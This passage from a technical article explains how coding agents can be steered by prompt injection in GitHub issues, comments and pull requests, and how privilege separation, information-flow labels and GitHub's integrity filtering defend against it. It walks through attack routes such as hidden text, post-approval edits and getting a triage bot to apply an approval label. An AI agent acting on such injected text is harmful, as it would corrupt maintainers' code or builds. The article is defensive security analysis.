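# Privilege separation and information-flow control for software engineering agents

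## What a coding agent reads and how untrusted text can steer it

Privilege separation and information-flow control are computer security techniques that predate language models. Privilege separation splits a program so that the part that handles risky input has little power to do damage. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data may go. Researchers now apply both to coding agents, which are language models run in a loop to complete software tasks by reading a repository (a project's files and their history), editing files and running commands. Much of the text a coding agent reads comes from strangers, and the agent can act on it.

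Suppose the maintainer of a public Python project with 2,048 files asks an agent to fix issue 412. Issues are bug reports and requests that people post on a project's public page, and this one came from a first-time contributor. The contributor reports that the project's date parser crashes on two-digit years, and includes a traceback (the listing Python prints when a program crashes) and a script that reproduces the crash. In one sentence, the contributor also asks for a change to the build configuration, the settings that control how the project is made into an installable package.

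### The loop and its single context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model makes no more tool calls. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system that uses the same kind of loop, in which the model writes a thought and a command (search, view, edit, run) at each step, then receives the result.

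For issue 412, the agent might fetch the issue, search for the date parser, open the file, run the reproduction script, edit the parser and run the tests. By the end, the prompt contains the maintainer's request, the stranger's report, the project's source code and the output of several programs, one after another. In Codex, every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from the first tool call is still present at the fortieth unless the harness has condensed the conversation. SWE-agent shortens all but the last five observations to a line each. Both ways of shortening the prompt are meant to save room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process in one query, and neither separates safe text from unsafe text.

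*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) represents a model call as F(p || d), where the model F receives the task prompt p and the data d joined into one string. Nothing in that string forces the model to treat p as instructions and d as data. Commercial interfaces attach a role to each message, which Bolin lists in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give a message, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes such rankings as a probabilistic safeguard at best. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with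 its own authority that an outsider can trick it into misusing.

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In issue 412, it is the sentence about the build configuration. Untrusted text is a much broader category that covers any content someone outside the set of trusted people could have written or influenced. All of issue 412 is untrusted, including the traceback, which may be genuine. For agents that run automatically when a project receives a change, *GitInject* (2026) lists web pages, issue bodies, descriptions of pull requests (proposed changes) and code comments in third-party packages as untrusted input.

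An agent that ignored every instruction it found in such text would be much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues give the case of an agent that has to summarise an issue, finds that the issue depends on another one, and reasonably decides to summarise both. Bug reports often contain instructions from strangers, such as "Run this script to see the crash", and an agent trying to fix the date parser should probably follow that one, in a safe environment. On their account, whether a new instruction is a helpful adjustment of the task or an injection depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, so it can't be judged by its wording alone.

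In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the maintainers' own agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first. When they replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

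These figures suggest that the danger is rare at present and that many attacks are crude, but they are weak grounds for relying on the model to resist injections. The count excludes injections in plain view, and the replay used the attacks as found, without tuning them against each model. Jacob and colleagues point out that defences based on training or detection tend to get worse as attackers adapt. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a check that is right 99% of the time leaves the other 1% to exploit, and anyone with an account can file another issue. These weaknesses explain the interest in designs that stay secure even when the model follows injected instructions.

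### Labels on data

Such designs need a record of where data came from. An integrity label records how far the source of a piece of data is trusted. The simplest scheme has two values, trusted for the maintainer's request and untrusted for issue 412. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. The password that lets the project publish a release is secret, while issue 412 is public. The two labels vary independently, so data can be both untrusted and secret, as a stranger's private report of a security hole is.

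Labels matter mostly because of what happens when data mix. Derived data takes the lowest integrity of its inputs. If the agent writes a summary from the maintainer's request and issue 412, the summary is untrusted, however sensible it looks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, state the rule with an ordering in which trusted (T) lies below untrusted (U), and an operation called join, written ⊔, that returns the lowest label at or above both inputs:

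T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

"Higher" in this ordering means more restricted, so the join of two labels gives the *lower* integrity. Labels can also be sets of people. An integrity label can name everyone who might have written the data, and the join is the union of the sets, so the summary has two possible writers, the maintainer and the contributor. A confidentiality label names everyone who may read the data, and the join is the intersection. If the maintainer and the release manager may read one file, and the maintainer and the security lead may read another, only the maintainer may read a note that quotes both. Operating systems and programming languages used labels like these decades before coding agents existed.

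Taint is the low-integrity label that passes to everything derived from untrusted data. One can often trace which input reached which output in ordinary code, but nobody can do so reliably in a language model. The basic scheme of Costa and colleagues therefore gives a model's response the join of the labels of everything in its prompt. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, concludes that anyone who gets text into the prompt should be treated as having complete control over the output, including any tool calls.

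Applying this to issue 412 shows why the whole subject is difficult. The agent reads the issue at its first step, so every action it proposes afterward is tainted, including both the correct edit to the date parser and the edit to the build configuration. A natural policy, which Costa and colleagues use as an example, permits a consequential action only if its label is trusted. That policy keeps the agent safe from the contributor but also prevents it from fixing the bug.

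A trusted party can deliberately raise the integrity label of some data, which is called endorsement. If the maintainer reads the reproduction script line by line and approves it as a test, its label changes from untrusted to trusted, though its text stays the same. An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A risk specific to repositories is that GitHub doesn't display some of the text in an issue, so a maintainer who approves the page on the screen may not have seen everything the agent receives.

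### Three harms

An attacker who controls part of issue 412 could pursue quite different goals, and defences that stop one may not stop another.

Injected text can let an attacker choose an agent's tool call, as when an agent fixing a bug reads an injected sentence and edits the build configuration, which the fix didn't require. An architecture can rule this out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. A designer can keep untrusted text away from the privileged model, which chooses and issues actions, or place a check outside the model that refuses consequential calls when the context contains untrusted text. Both approaches work even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, provided that the text is labelled correctly and no action can bypass the check.

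**The attacker chooses an argument or a branch.** The call is part of the task, but the attacker fills in a detail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it reads the calendar, it commits to a plan of reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. The equivalent for issue 412 is a plan to open and edit whichever file the traceback names. The contributor supplied the traceback and can make it name the build configuration. An attacker can also control a branch. If the plan is to edit the parser when the script reproduces the crash and to close the issue otherwise, whoever wrote the script decides which happens.

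Architecture can reduce this harm considerably. A policy can require trusted values for the most important arguments. Costa and colleagues, for instance, require a message's recipient to be trusted but let its text depend on untrusted sources. A designer can also restrict the data extracted from the issue to a number or a choice from a fixed list. Untrusted text can still have some influence wherever the task depends on the issue's contents. Coding agents are harder to protect because their most useful tool is a shell, which takes the entire command as its argument. A plan that fixes the step "run a shell command" but lets untrusted text supply the command provides no useful protection.

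**The attacker misleads the agent into writing a bad patch while every tool call looks normal.** Suppose the contributor claims that the year "70" should mean 2070, when the project has always meant 1970. The agent opens the right file, changes the right function and runs the tests. The patch stops the crash and the contributor's script runs without errors, but the dates in some users' records shift by a century. The patch could also contain a security hole. In their case study of a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list insecure code and malicious packages among the dangers. They note that a hijacked agent needn't download a malicious package itself, because it can add a line that imports the package and leave the developer to install it.

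No architecture discussed here can rule this out. Jacob and colleagues exclude attempts to mislead a model with false inputs from their threat model because, they argue, such inputs leave the agent's underlying task unchanged. That is a reasonable way to define prompt injection, but the maintainer still ends up with the bad patch. The problem seems unavoidable in principle, because the agent has to learn something from the report to repair the parser, and any channel that can carry a true statement about the bug can also carry a false one, even if it carries only a yes or a no. A policy can still limit the damage, for example by refusing any patch for issue 412 that touches the build configuration. Checking whether the change to the parser is correct requires tests and human review.

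### Two benchmarks and two measures

Researchers judge these designs mostly on two collections of tasks. One is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 tasks from real GitHub issues in 12 Python repositories, whose codebases average 3,010 non-test files. The agent receives the issue and the code and must produce a patch, which counts as correct if it applies and the associated tests pass. However, *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) mentions that some of the issues are underspecified and some of the tests are misleading.

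*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks in simulated office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking settings, but has no coding suite. The original version combines these tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. After each run, fixed code inspects the state of the simulated environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met.

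Utility is the share of benchmark tasks an agent completes correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility both without an attack and with injections present. When injections are present, a run counts toward utility only if the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects.

Attack success rate and utility each mean little alone. An agent that refuses all work scores zero on both. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it lacks the ability to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection had redirected them.

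Security benchmarks for coding agents can also miss attacks that corrupt a patch. *Twin Agent* (2026) adds injections to SWE-bench issues that ask the agent to write or delete a file, and counts an attack as successful when the agent does so. This measure detects hijacked tool calls, but if an injection led the agent to write a patch that gets the century wrong, the benchmark would record only a failed test and therefore lost utility. If the tests don't cover two-digit years after 1969, it would record a correctly solved task and no attack.

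## What privilege separation and information-flow control taught before language models

Long before coding agents existed, engineers had to run programs that took untrusted input and also had dangerous privileges. Their experience with splitting programs and labelling data gives some idea of how the same techniques might work for agents.

### OpenSSH's two processes

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server accepts data from anyone who connects, including people without an account. It also needs superuser privilege, which is unlimited power over the machine, to sign messages with the machine's private key, check passwords and open terminals for users. In older versions, a single process handled each connection and held this privilege throughout, so a stranger who found a mistake in the code that decodes network packets could take over the machine.

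*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting that process in two. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child. Before the child reads any network data, it switches to a user identity with no special powers and confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files. The child then handles all the network traffic. The operating system keeps it out of the monitor's memory, so it has to send the monitor a request when it needs a privileged operation.

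A login goes through these requests in a fixed order. The child first requests key-exchange numbers, which the monitor looks up in a file, and a signature that proves the server's identity. It then submits a user name, and the monitor checks whether that user may log in. The monitor accepts a password or public key to check only after this step. A table lists the valid requests at each stage, some of which the child may make only once. If the child sends any other request, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, the child passes its state to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child with only that user's privileges.

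The requests also reveal as little as possible to the child. The child never receives the private key, but sends a digest of the key exchange and gets a signature back. When a login method uses a challenge and a response, the monitor stores the challenge it issued and checks the response against it, without relying on the child's account. When a user needs a terminal, the monitor opens it and passes the child a capability, which in operating-system security means an unforgeable right to use one resource.

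After the split, 17,589 lines of code (67.7%) ran without privilege and 8,391 lines (32.3%) still ran with it, counting the outside libraries. About 25% of OpenSSH's own code was privileged, and the monitor itself was 900 lines. Provos and colleagues infer that about two-thirds of new bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privilege. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly throughout the code.

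The actual bugs are better evidence. Provos and colleagues discuss five security holes that could have given an attacker superuser privilege, and the split contains all of them. Some were unknown when Provos and colleagues wrote the code, and one was in a compression library from another project, so no review of OpenSSH's own source could have found it. The split changed about 2% of the existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

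The split leaves the interface as the main place to attack. Someone who has taken over the child can send malformed requests to look for a bug in the monitor, so Provos and colleagues allowed few requests and checked them strictly. A badly designed interface could also have exposed everything without any bug. If the monitor had accepted requests for the private key, an attacker could have obtained it even with the other 17,589 lines perfectly isolated.

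### Rules for where data may flow

OpenSSH's monitor controls what the child may request, but it doesn't track data after handing it over. Access control in general has this limit, including when it is applied to coding agents. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs a secret key to upload a software image to a server. An access rule has to let the agent have the key, but it can't control where the agent then sends it.

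*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives a mathematical account of rules that follow the data. Denning assigns every file, variable and user to a security class and specifies which classes may flow into which. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, it must also be allowed to copy *a* directly to *c*, since otherwise two legal steps would produce an illegal flow. From a few requirements like this, Denning shows that the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a join, the lowest class that both may flow into. In one example, the classes are sets of record types, and data in class A may flow to class B exactly when A ⊆ B. A note that draws on medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may only go to places whose class includes both.

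Denning's examples are about secrecy. Biba's integrity rule, from 1977, uses the same structure to prevent sabotage. A process may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and write only to data no more trustworthy than itself. Both kinds of rule can use sets of people as labels. Let W(x) be everyone who may have influenced x, and R(x) everyone who may read it. For a process p and a file x:

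- p may read x only if W(x) ⊆ W(p) and R(p) ⊆ R(x).
- p may write x only if W(p) ⊆ W(x) and R(x) ⊆ R(p).

Suppose there are only two people, the maintainer (M) and the contributor (C) who filed issue 412. A triage process handles incoming issues, and a release process publishes new versions.

| | Triage process: W = {M, C}, R = {M, C} | Release process: W = {M}, R = {M} |
|---|---|---|
| Issue page: W = {M, C}, R = {M, C} | read and write | neither |
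| Build configuration: W = {M}, R = {M, C} | read only | read only |
| Release password: W = {M}, R = {M} | neither | read and write |

The triage process can't write to the build configuration because the contributor may have influenced the process, and only the maintainer may influence that file ({M, C} is not a subset of {M}). The release process can't write to it either, for reasons of secrecy, because the file is public and the process may have read the password. To edit the build configuration, the maintainer would need a third process, with W = {M} and R = {M, C}, that has read neither the issue nor the password. These decisions don't depend on what the issue contains or what the process does with it.

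Three research systems of the 2000s, Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, enforced rules of this kind by labelling running processes and files. Labels on whole processes are coarse, but the system can apply them without analysing the code inside a process, which makes them attractive for running untrusted build scripts.

Labelling individual variables is more precise but much harder, because information can flow between variables without being copied. Denning's example is a statement that sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* was nonzero beforehand, anyone who sees *b* afterward learns whether *a* was 0, even if the assignment never ran. She calls this an implicit flow.

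Denning presents a short program by Fenton that exploits such flows. Let *a* be a secret true-or-false value, and let *b* and *c* both start out false and public. The program sets *c* to true if *a* is false, and then sets *b* to true if *c* is false. If *a* is true, the first step does nothing, so *c* stays false and public, and the second step sets *b* to true and leaves it public. If *a* is false, *c* becomes true and secret, the second step does nothing, and *b* stays false and public. Either way, *b* ends up equal to *a* but labeled public. Denning's remedy is to have the compiler insert an instruction after the first step that raises the label of *c* whether or not the assignment ran. The compiler can do this because everything that either branch could change appears in the program text.

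### Label creep, and who may make exceptions

A strict rule forbids a trusted process from reading untrusted data. A more lenient rule permits the read and lowers the process's integrity to match. If the release process in the example reads the issue page, its W grows from {M} to {M, C}, and it loses the right to write to anything that only the maintainer may influence. Reading trusted files afterward doesn't restore that right. This way, a process can lock itself out of the files it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it.

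This is label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until a process can use almost nothing for a protected action. Denning describes several early systems in which labels could only become more restrictive, including ADEPT-50, where a process's class depended on every file it had opened. She concludes that a system in which all labels change with use would be impractical. Two decades later, Myers and Liskov complained in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997) that existing models still restricted computation too much. In a later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, they admitted that information-flow control "has been difficult to put into practice". These researchers had a new model to propose and didn't measure how much work labels prevented, but their judgements fit the contrast with OpenSSH, whose users lost nothing they would notice.

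Any usable system therefore needs exceptions. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label, and endorsement raises an integrity label. In older systems, a central authority had to approve every declassification. In Myers and Liskov's model, each owner of the data sets a separate policy and can relax only that policy, without central approval. The label {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3} means that owner o1 permits readers r1 and r2, and owner o2 permits r2 and r3. Only r2 may read the data, because only r2 has permission from both owners. When a program combines two values, the result keeps every owner from both. If an owner appears on both values, the result keeps only the readers that owner allowed on both. A repository also has many sources with different interests, so labels with owners could suit it well.

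Their main example is a medical study. Researchers (R) want to analyse patient records with a statistics package whose makers (S) want to keep their own database private. The patient data has the label {R: R, S} and the database has {S: S}. A result computed from both has the label {R: R, S; S: S}, so at first only S may read it. The package then removes its own restriction, leaving {R: R, S}, and the researchers can see the result. The package's makers can never release the patient data to anyone else, because they are readers of it and not owners. In the other example, a bank has to add customers' private transactions to its own total, and only one small component has the authority to declassify amounts for both sides. As in OpenSSH, everyone has to trust only a small part of the system.

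Ownership determines who may declassify data, but an attacker may still be able to trick the owner's code into doing so. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, develops a condition against this that Zdancewic and Myers had introduced earlier. Declassification is robust if an attacker can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. For example, suppose a program copies a secret *z* to a public variable if a switch *x* is on. An attacker who can set *x* decides whether the release happens, and one who can put a different secret in *z* decides what the program releases. If attackers can do neither, they learn no more by interfering than by watching, and a reviewer only has to check that the releases are acceptable when nobody is interfering.

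The same test is useful for endorsement. Suppose an agent treats a script as trusted whenever the issue contains the words "approved by the maintainer". The contributor can type those words and so controls the endorsement, which therefore protects nothing. To prevent this, the agent would have to take the approval from a record that only the maintainer can write to.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that full robustness is too strict for many useful programs. Even a password check fails it, because a stranger's guess determines which fact the server reveals. They define a weaker version, qualified robustness, in which the programmer marks the places where untrusted data may influence the release of information. An agent that fixes bugs for strangers would need such places too, since their reports are supposed to influence the patch.

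Some information escapes all of these rules through covert channels, which are side effects that no label covers, such as how heavily a process loads the machine. Denning leaves covert channels out of her model, and Myers and Liskov leave out timing. Labels can even create a covert channel. If a file disappears from a user's view whenever its label rises, a program can signal one bit by raising the label or leaving it alone. In issue 412, the contributor can see whether the agent replied and how long it took, whatever the labels on the reply. Covert channels mostly threaten secrets, because they normally need a receiver who is trying to decode them, and the part of an agent that edits the code isn't trying to decode hidden signals from the contributor.

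### How far the comparison with coding agents holds

Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker who finds a bug gains complete control of the child, and ask what the child could then do. A designer can make the same assumption about a model that reads issue 412. This is probably the most useful lesson from OpenSSH, because the design's security then doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections.

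OpenSSH's interface is harder to copy. Its monitor can compare each request with something it already has, and a password is either right or wrong. A monitor for a coding agent might receive the request "change the date parser so that two-digit years work", and nothing on the maintainer's machine determines whether a particular edit is right. A designer could restrict the reading side to a form with fields for a file name, a line number and an error type, which would be close to OpenSSH's table of requests. But bug reports are useful partly because they contain details no form anticipates, such as which century "70" should belong to.

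OpenSSH's programmers could also write their table in advance, because a login server always does the same job. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse and that the powers it should have change with each task. When the user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, it needs write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different powers, and its context may by then contain untrusted text. Clearing the context before working out the new policy is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

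The monitor is also readable, with 900 lines of ordinary code that always give the same answer to the same request. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if an agent's privileged part is a language model, the same prompt can produce different outputs, and nobody can prove that the model will always follow a policy. To avoid relying on the model, a designer can have a reference monitor, a small trusted component outside the model, make the final check of every action against the policy.

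The comparison is weakest for tracing data. Denning's compiler could prevent the leak in Fenton's program because it could analyze both branches. A model has no program text to analyze in this way, so its output has to take the join of all the labels in its prompt, which immediately brings back label creep. Christodorescu and colleagues regard more precise tracking through models as an open problem. A model's context therefore behaves like a labelled process in Asbestos or Flume, with one label for everything inside it. To get finer labels, a designer has to control which data enters which context, because ordinary code can still keep the sources apart before they enter.

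## Labelling repository data by author, review status and origin

A repository's host already holds many of the facts needed to assign integrity labels. GitHub records who wrote each issue, comment and commit, that person's connection to the project, and whether a maintainer accepted the work. In 2026 it was turning these records into labels for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, its system for automated jobs. A maintainer describes a task in plain language, and GitHub compiles the description into an ordinary Actions job. GitHub (2026) opened the service as a public preview on 11 June and suggested using it to triage issues, analyse failed builds and update documentation.

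GitHub calls the labelling feature integrity filtering. The agent's requests to GitHub pass through a gateway, a program that labels every item in the response and removes those below a minimum level before the model receives the rest. The label depends on the item's author and on decisions by maintainers, not on its wording. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from the company's research group, GitHub Next, justifies this choice on the grounds that maintainers have to keep adjusting content filters as attackers adapt.

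### The five levels

Most labels start from author association, a field in which GitHub states an author's relationship to a repository. It separates owners, members of the owning organisation and invited collaborators from outsiders. Among outsiders, it distinguishes people who have contributed code before, people contributing to this repository for the first time, people new to contributing anywhere on GitHub, and people with no association at all. GitHub's reference documentation maps these categories onto five levels:

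| Level | Items at this level |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the project's default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by owners, members, collaborators and trusted accounts; pull requests from a branch of a public repository itself; everything in a private repository |
| unapproved | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Items by people new to GitHub or with no association |
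| blocked | Items by accounts the maintainer has blocked |

Most outsiders propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. Creating a branch in the repository itself requires write permission, which is presumably why pull requests from those branches count as approved.

The maintainer chooses any of the first four levels as the minimum. A minimum of "approved" admits approved and merged items, and a minimum of "none" admits everything except items by blocked accounts. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March announced that the minimum defaults to "approved" in public repositories and "none" in private and internal ones. Workflows that authenticated as a GitHub App (a registered program with its own permissions) were exempt from the public default until a release on 21 March, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March.

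### Combining the signals

A maintainer may want to admit one stranger's issue or hide one colleague's comment, so the base level can change. Some of these changes use GitHub's issue labels, which are the tags such as "bug" that people attach to issues and pull requests, and which have nothing to do with integrity labels until a maintainer gives them that role. GitHub Next applies the signals in this order:

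1. Author association sets the base level. (The reference documentation also counts merge status and whether the repository is private.)
2. Accounts on a list of trusted users or trusted bots rise to approved.
3. An issue label that the maintainer has designated as an approval label raises the item to approved.
4. An endorsement reaction, such as a thumbs-up from a qualified maintainer, also raises it to approved.
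5. A disapproval reaction, such as a thumbs-down, caps the level, by default at none.
6. A block on the author overrides everything else.

For authors who aren't blocked, this amounts to a short formula over the ordering none < unapproved < approved < merged:

level = min(d, max(b, u))

Here *b* is the base level, *u* is approved if any of steps 2 to 4 applies and none otherwise, and *d* is the cap from step 5, or merged if nobody has disapproved. Issue 412 has *b* = unapproved because a first-time contributor wrote it. If the maintainer adds an approval label, the result is min(merged, max(unapproved, approved)) = approved. If a second maintainer then gives the issue a thumbs-down, *d* and the result both become none, because disapproval overrides approval whenever two maintainers disagree.

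The reference documentation adds refusal labels, which GitHub Next's post doesn't include. These issue labels set an item to "none" even if it has approval labels, so they work like a thumbs-down reaction. Reactions count only if the maintainer turns them on.

A guard and a reference monitor filter the data. The guard contains all the rules about GitHub. It uses the tool call and the response's metadata to work out each item's label, then attaches the label as a set of tags. The reference monitor checks whether the item has every tag that the agent's minimum requires. It compares tags such as "approved:myorg/web-app" as plain strings, without interpreting them. A larger set of tags means more trust, unlike the sets of possible writers described earlier, where a larger set meant less trust.

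With this division, GitHub can support another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, by writing a new guard and leaving the monitor unchanged. The monitor also stays small enough to review. But it can't detect a wrong label, so the guard has to label every kind of item GitHub can return correctly. GitHub's notes for a March 2026 gateway release record a correction to how the guard treated bots that maintainers had explicitly listed as trusted.

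### The thread on issue 412

Suppose issue 412 has four comments and a link to pull request 388, which last changed the date parser. Six different people wrote the issue, the comments and the pull request.

| Item | Author | Level | Minimums that admit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request 388 | Outside contributor, merged by the maintainer | merged | all four |
| Comment that "70" must mean 1970 | Maintainer | approved | approved, unapproved, none |
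| Issue 412 | First-time contributor | unapproved | unapproved, none |
| Comment tracing the crash to one function | Past contributor | unapproved | unapproved, none |
| Comment offering a different test script | Person new to GitHub | none | none |
| Comment advertising a package | Blocked account | blocked | no minimum |

The agent receives one of the six items at "merged", two at "approved", four at "unapproved" and five at "none". At "approved", the default for this public project, it learns from the maintainer that "70" must mean 1970, but it does not receive the bug report, the traceback or the script, so it has part of the answer without knowing what the problem is.

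Lowering the minimum to "unapproved" restores both the report and the sentence about the build configuration, because the label covers the whole issue. A filter based on authorship can't separate a useful traceback from an injected sentence when the same person wrote both.

The remaining option is endorsement, which takes the maintainer a few seconds. If the maintainer adds an approval label to issue 412, an agent at "approved" receives the report and the maintainer's comment but not the other outsiders' comments, which is a sensible selection. The injected sentence still reaches the agent unless the maintainer notices it and declines to approve the issue. Noticing it is harder if it is in text that GitHub doesn't display.

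An agent whose minimum is "merged" can't receive any issue through the gateway, including one the maintainer wrote. Issues can't be merged, and endorsement can't help because promotions stop at "approved".

### Recommended levels for different jobs

GitHub Next recommends "merged" for agents that review or refactor code, "unapproved" for agents that triage and label issues, and "approved" for agents that update documentation. The reference documentation allows either "merged" or "approved" for workflows that review or change code. It limits "none" to jobs such as spam detection, where nobody should apply the output without checking it.

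"Merged" suits refactoring, since the agent only needs code that already exists. It suits code review less well because an open pull request hasn't been merged. The agent would have to get the proposed change another way, such as from files already copied to the machine it runs on, which the gateway doesn't filter.

Fixing a bug reported by a stranger doesn't fit neatly under any of the three recommendations. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automating the upkeep of a public project, recommends "approved" or "merged" for any agent that opens pull requests or applies patches. Under that advice, a person has to endorse each outside report before an agent may work on it. This is probably the safest simple policy for issue 412, but the project gives up automatic repair for strangers' reports, which may be most of the reports on a popular project.

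The guide puts a triage agent called Repo Assist in front of the agents that change code, to read, classify and route new issues and pull requests. The guide says Repo Assist sees all incoming content, but recommends running it at "unapproved", which withholds items by people with no association with the repository. GitHub might put the author of issue 412 in that category, for example if they had only ever filed bug reports, and Repo Assist then couldn't fetch the issue through the gateway either. The workflow's "safe outputs", a list of the only changes it may make on GitHub, limit the damage if an injection gets through.

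The "unapproved" level is also a weak barrier to an attacker, because it admits first-time contributors and a single accepted spelling fix makes someone a past contributor. GitHub Next's post gives no measurements of attack success or utility at any level, so the recommendations rest on reasoning about who can write what.

### Trusted accounts and untrusted words

Every promotion ultimately depends on a maintainer's account. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over such an account and posts malicious comments, the filter will label them approved. The attacker could also endorse issues filed from a second account. Once somebody notices the takeover, a security team can add the stolen account to a list of blocked users that applies to every workflow in the organisation. The agent's requests to GitHub then no longer return the account's issues and comments. Any code the attacker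 has merged stays in the project's files until someone removes it.

An attacker may not need the account if software can give the approval. The documented rule for approval labels depends only on whether the item has the label, whereas for reactions the gateway checks who reacted and by default counts only owners, members and collaborators. GitHub Next's sample configuration designates two approval labels, "agent-approved" and "triaged", and on many projects a bot or a triage agent might reasonably apply "triaged". If an agent reads issue 412 at "unapproved" and is allowed to apply "triaged", an injected sentence could cause it to apply the label, and the issue would then reach the agents that edit code. The contributor would have influenced the decision to trust the contributor, which Myers and colleagues' robustness condition is meant to exclude. A maintainer can avoid this by reserving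 one label for people and forbidding every automated job to apply it.

Bots' comments create a similar problem. The gateway has a built-in list of trusted bots, which includes GitHub's Copilot and Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the packages a project uses. Dependabot's account is probably hard to steal, but its pull requests can quote release notes written by the maintainers of those packages. The github-actions account posts whatever a workflow tells it to, which could include error messages from a stranger's code. Under the join rule, a comment that quotes untrusted text would be untrusted. A rule based on the author instead gives the comment the level of the account that posted it, which raises the quoted text to approved even though no one endorsed it.

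Quoting can also give the same text two different labels. If the maintainer replies to issue 412 and copies the report into the reply, the copy is labelled approved while the original remains unapproved. A guard could look for quote markers at the start of lines, but it can't recognise every paraphrase or pasted log. The label on a comment is best understood as identifying who posted it.

This difference between poster and source matters more in private repositories, because GitHub counts every item there as approved, presumably because outsiders can't post in them. But outsiders can still supply text that employees or programs bring in, such as customers' emails, support tickets, crash reports and copies of public issues. In a private repository, setting the minimum to "approved" removes only items that someone has blocked or marked down, and the default minimum of "none" leaves even the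 marked-down items in. Companies that import outside material into private issues would do better to keep it in a separate place with a lower label.

### Edits after endorsement

Suppose the maintainer approves issue 412 on Monday, when it contains only the bug report. On Tuesday the contributor edits it to add the sentence about the build configuration. An agent reads the issue on Wednesday.

Neither GitHub Next's post nor the reference documentation describes what happens to an endorsement when the text changes. The documented rules attach approval to an item without mentioning a version or a time, so the edited issue would apparently still be approved. GitHub's *Improper Access Control*, which documents a check in the code scanner CodeQL, describes the same pattern in workflows that use an issue label to approve code but let an attacker change the code afterward. It rates the problem 9.3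 for severity and advises developers to prevent changes to the code once the label is set.

CodeAnt AI, a security vendor, describes a partial remedy in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub workflows. The program is meant to leave out comments created or edited after the event that triggered the run. CodeAnt found a bug that let an outsider control some of this later text in a run that had permission to edit, commit and push code. Even a correct cutoff wouldn't catch an edit made after the text was approved but before the run was triggered. To catch that edit, the cutoff has to be the time of approval, or the approval has to include a fingerprint of the exact text, so that any edit cancels it.

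Commits already work this way. Git, the system that stores a project's history, identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, so changing the contents produces a different commit. But GitHub lets authors edit a pull request's description after a merge, and the highest level covers merged pull requests by any author. If the guard applies the rule as documented, the outsider who wrote pull request 388 could add an injection to its description today, and agents at every minimum level would receive it as merged content. A stricter guard would give the merged label only to the commits and label the description by its author.

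### Merged files that nobody read closely

A merge shows that somebody with authority accepted a change, but not that anybody read it. Suppose that 700 of the example project's 2,048 files are vendored dependencies (copies of other projects' code), 300 are test fixtures (sample inputs for the tests), and 48 were generated by a program. The maintainers wrote and reviewed the other 1,000, but the commits that added all 2,048 files count as merged.

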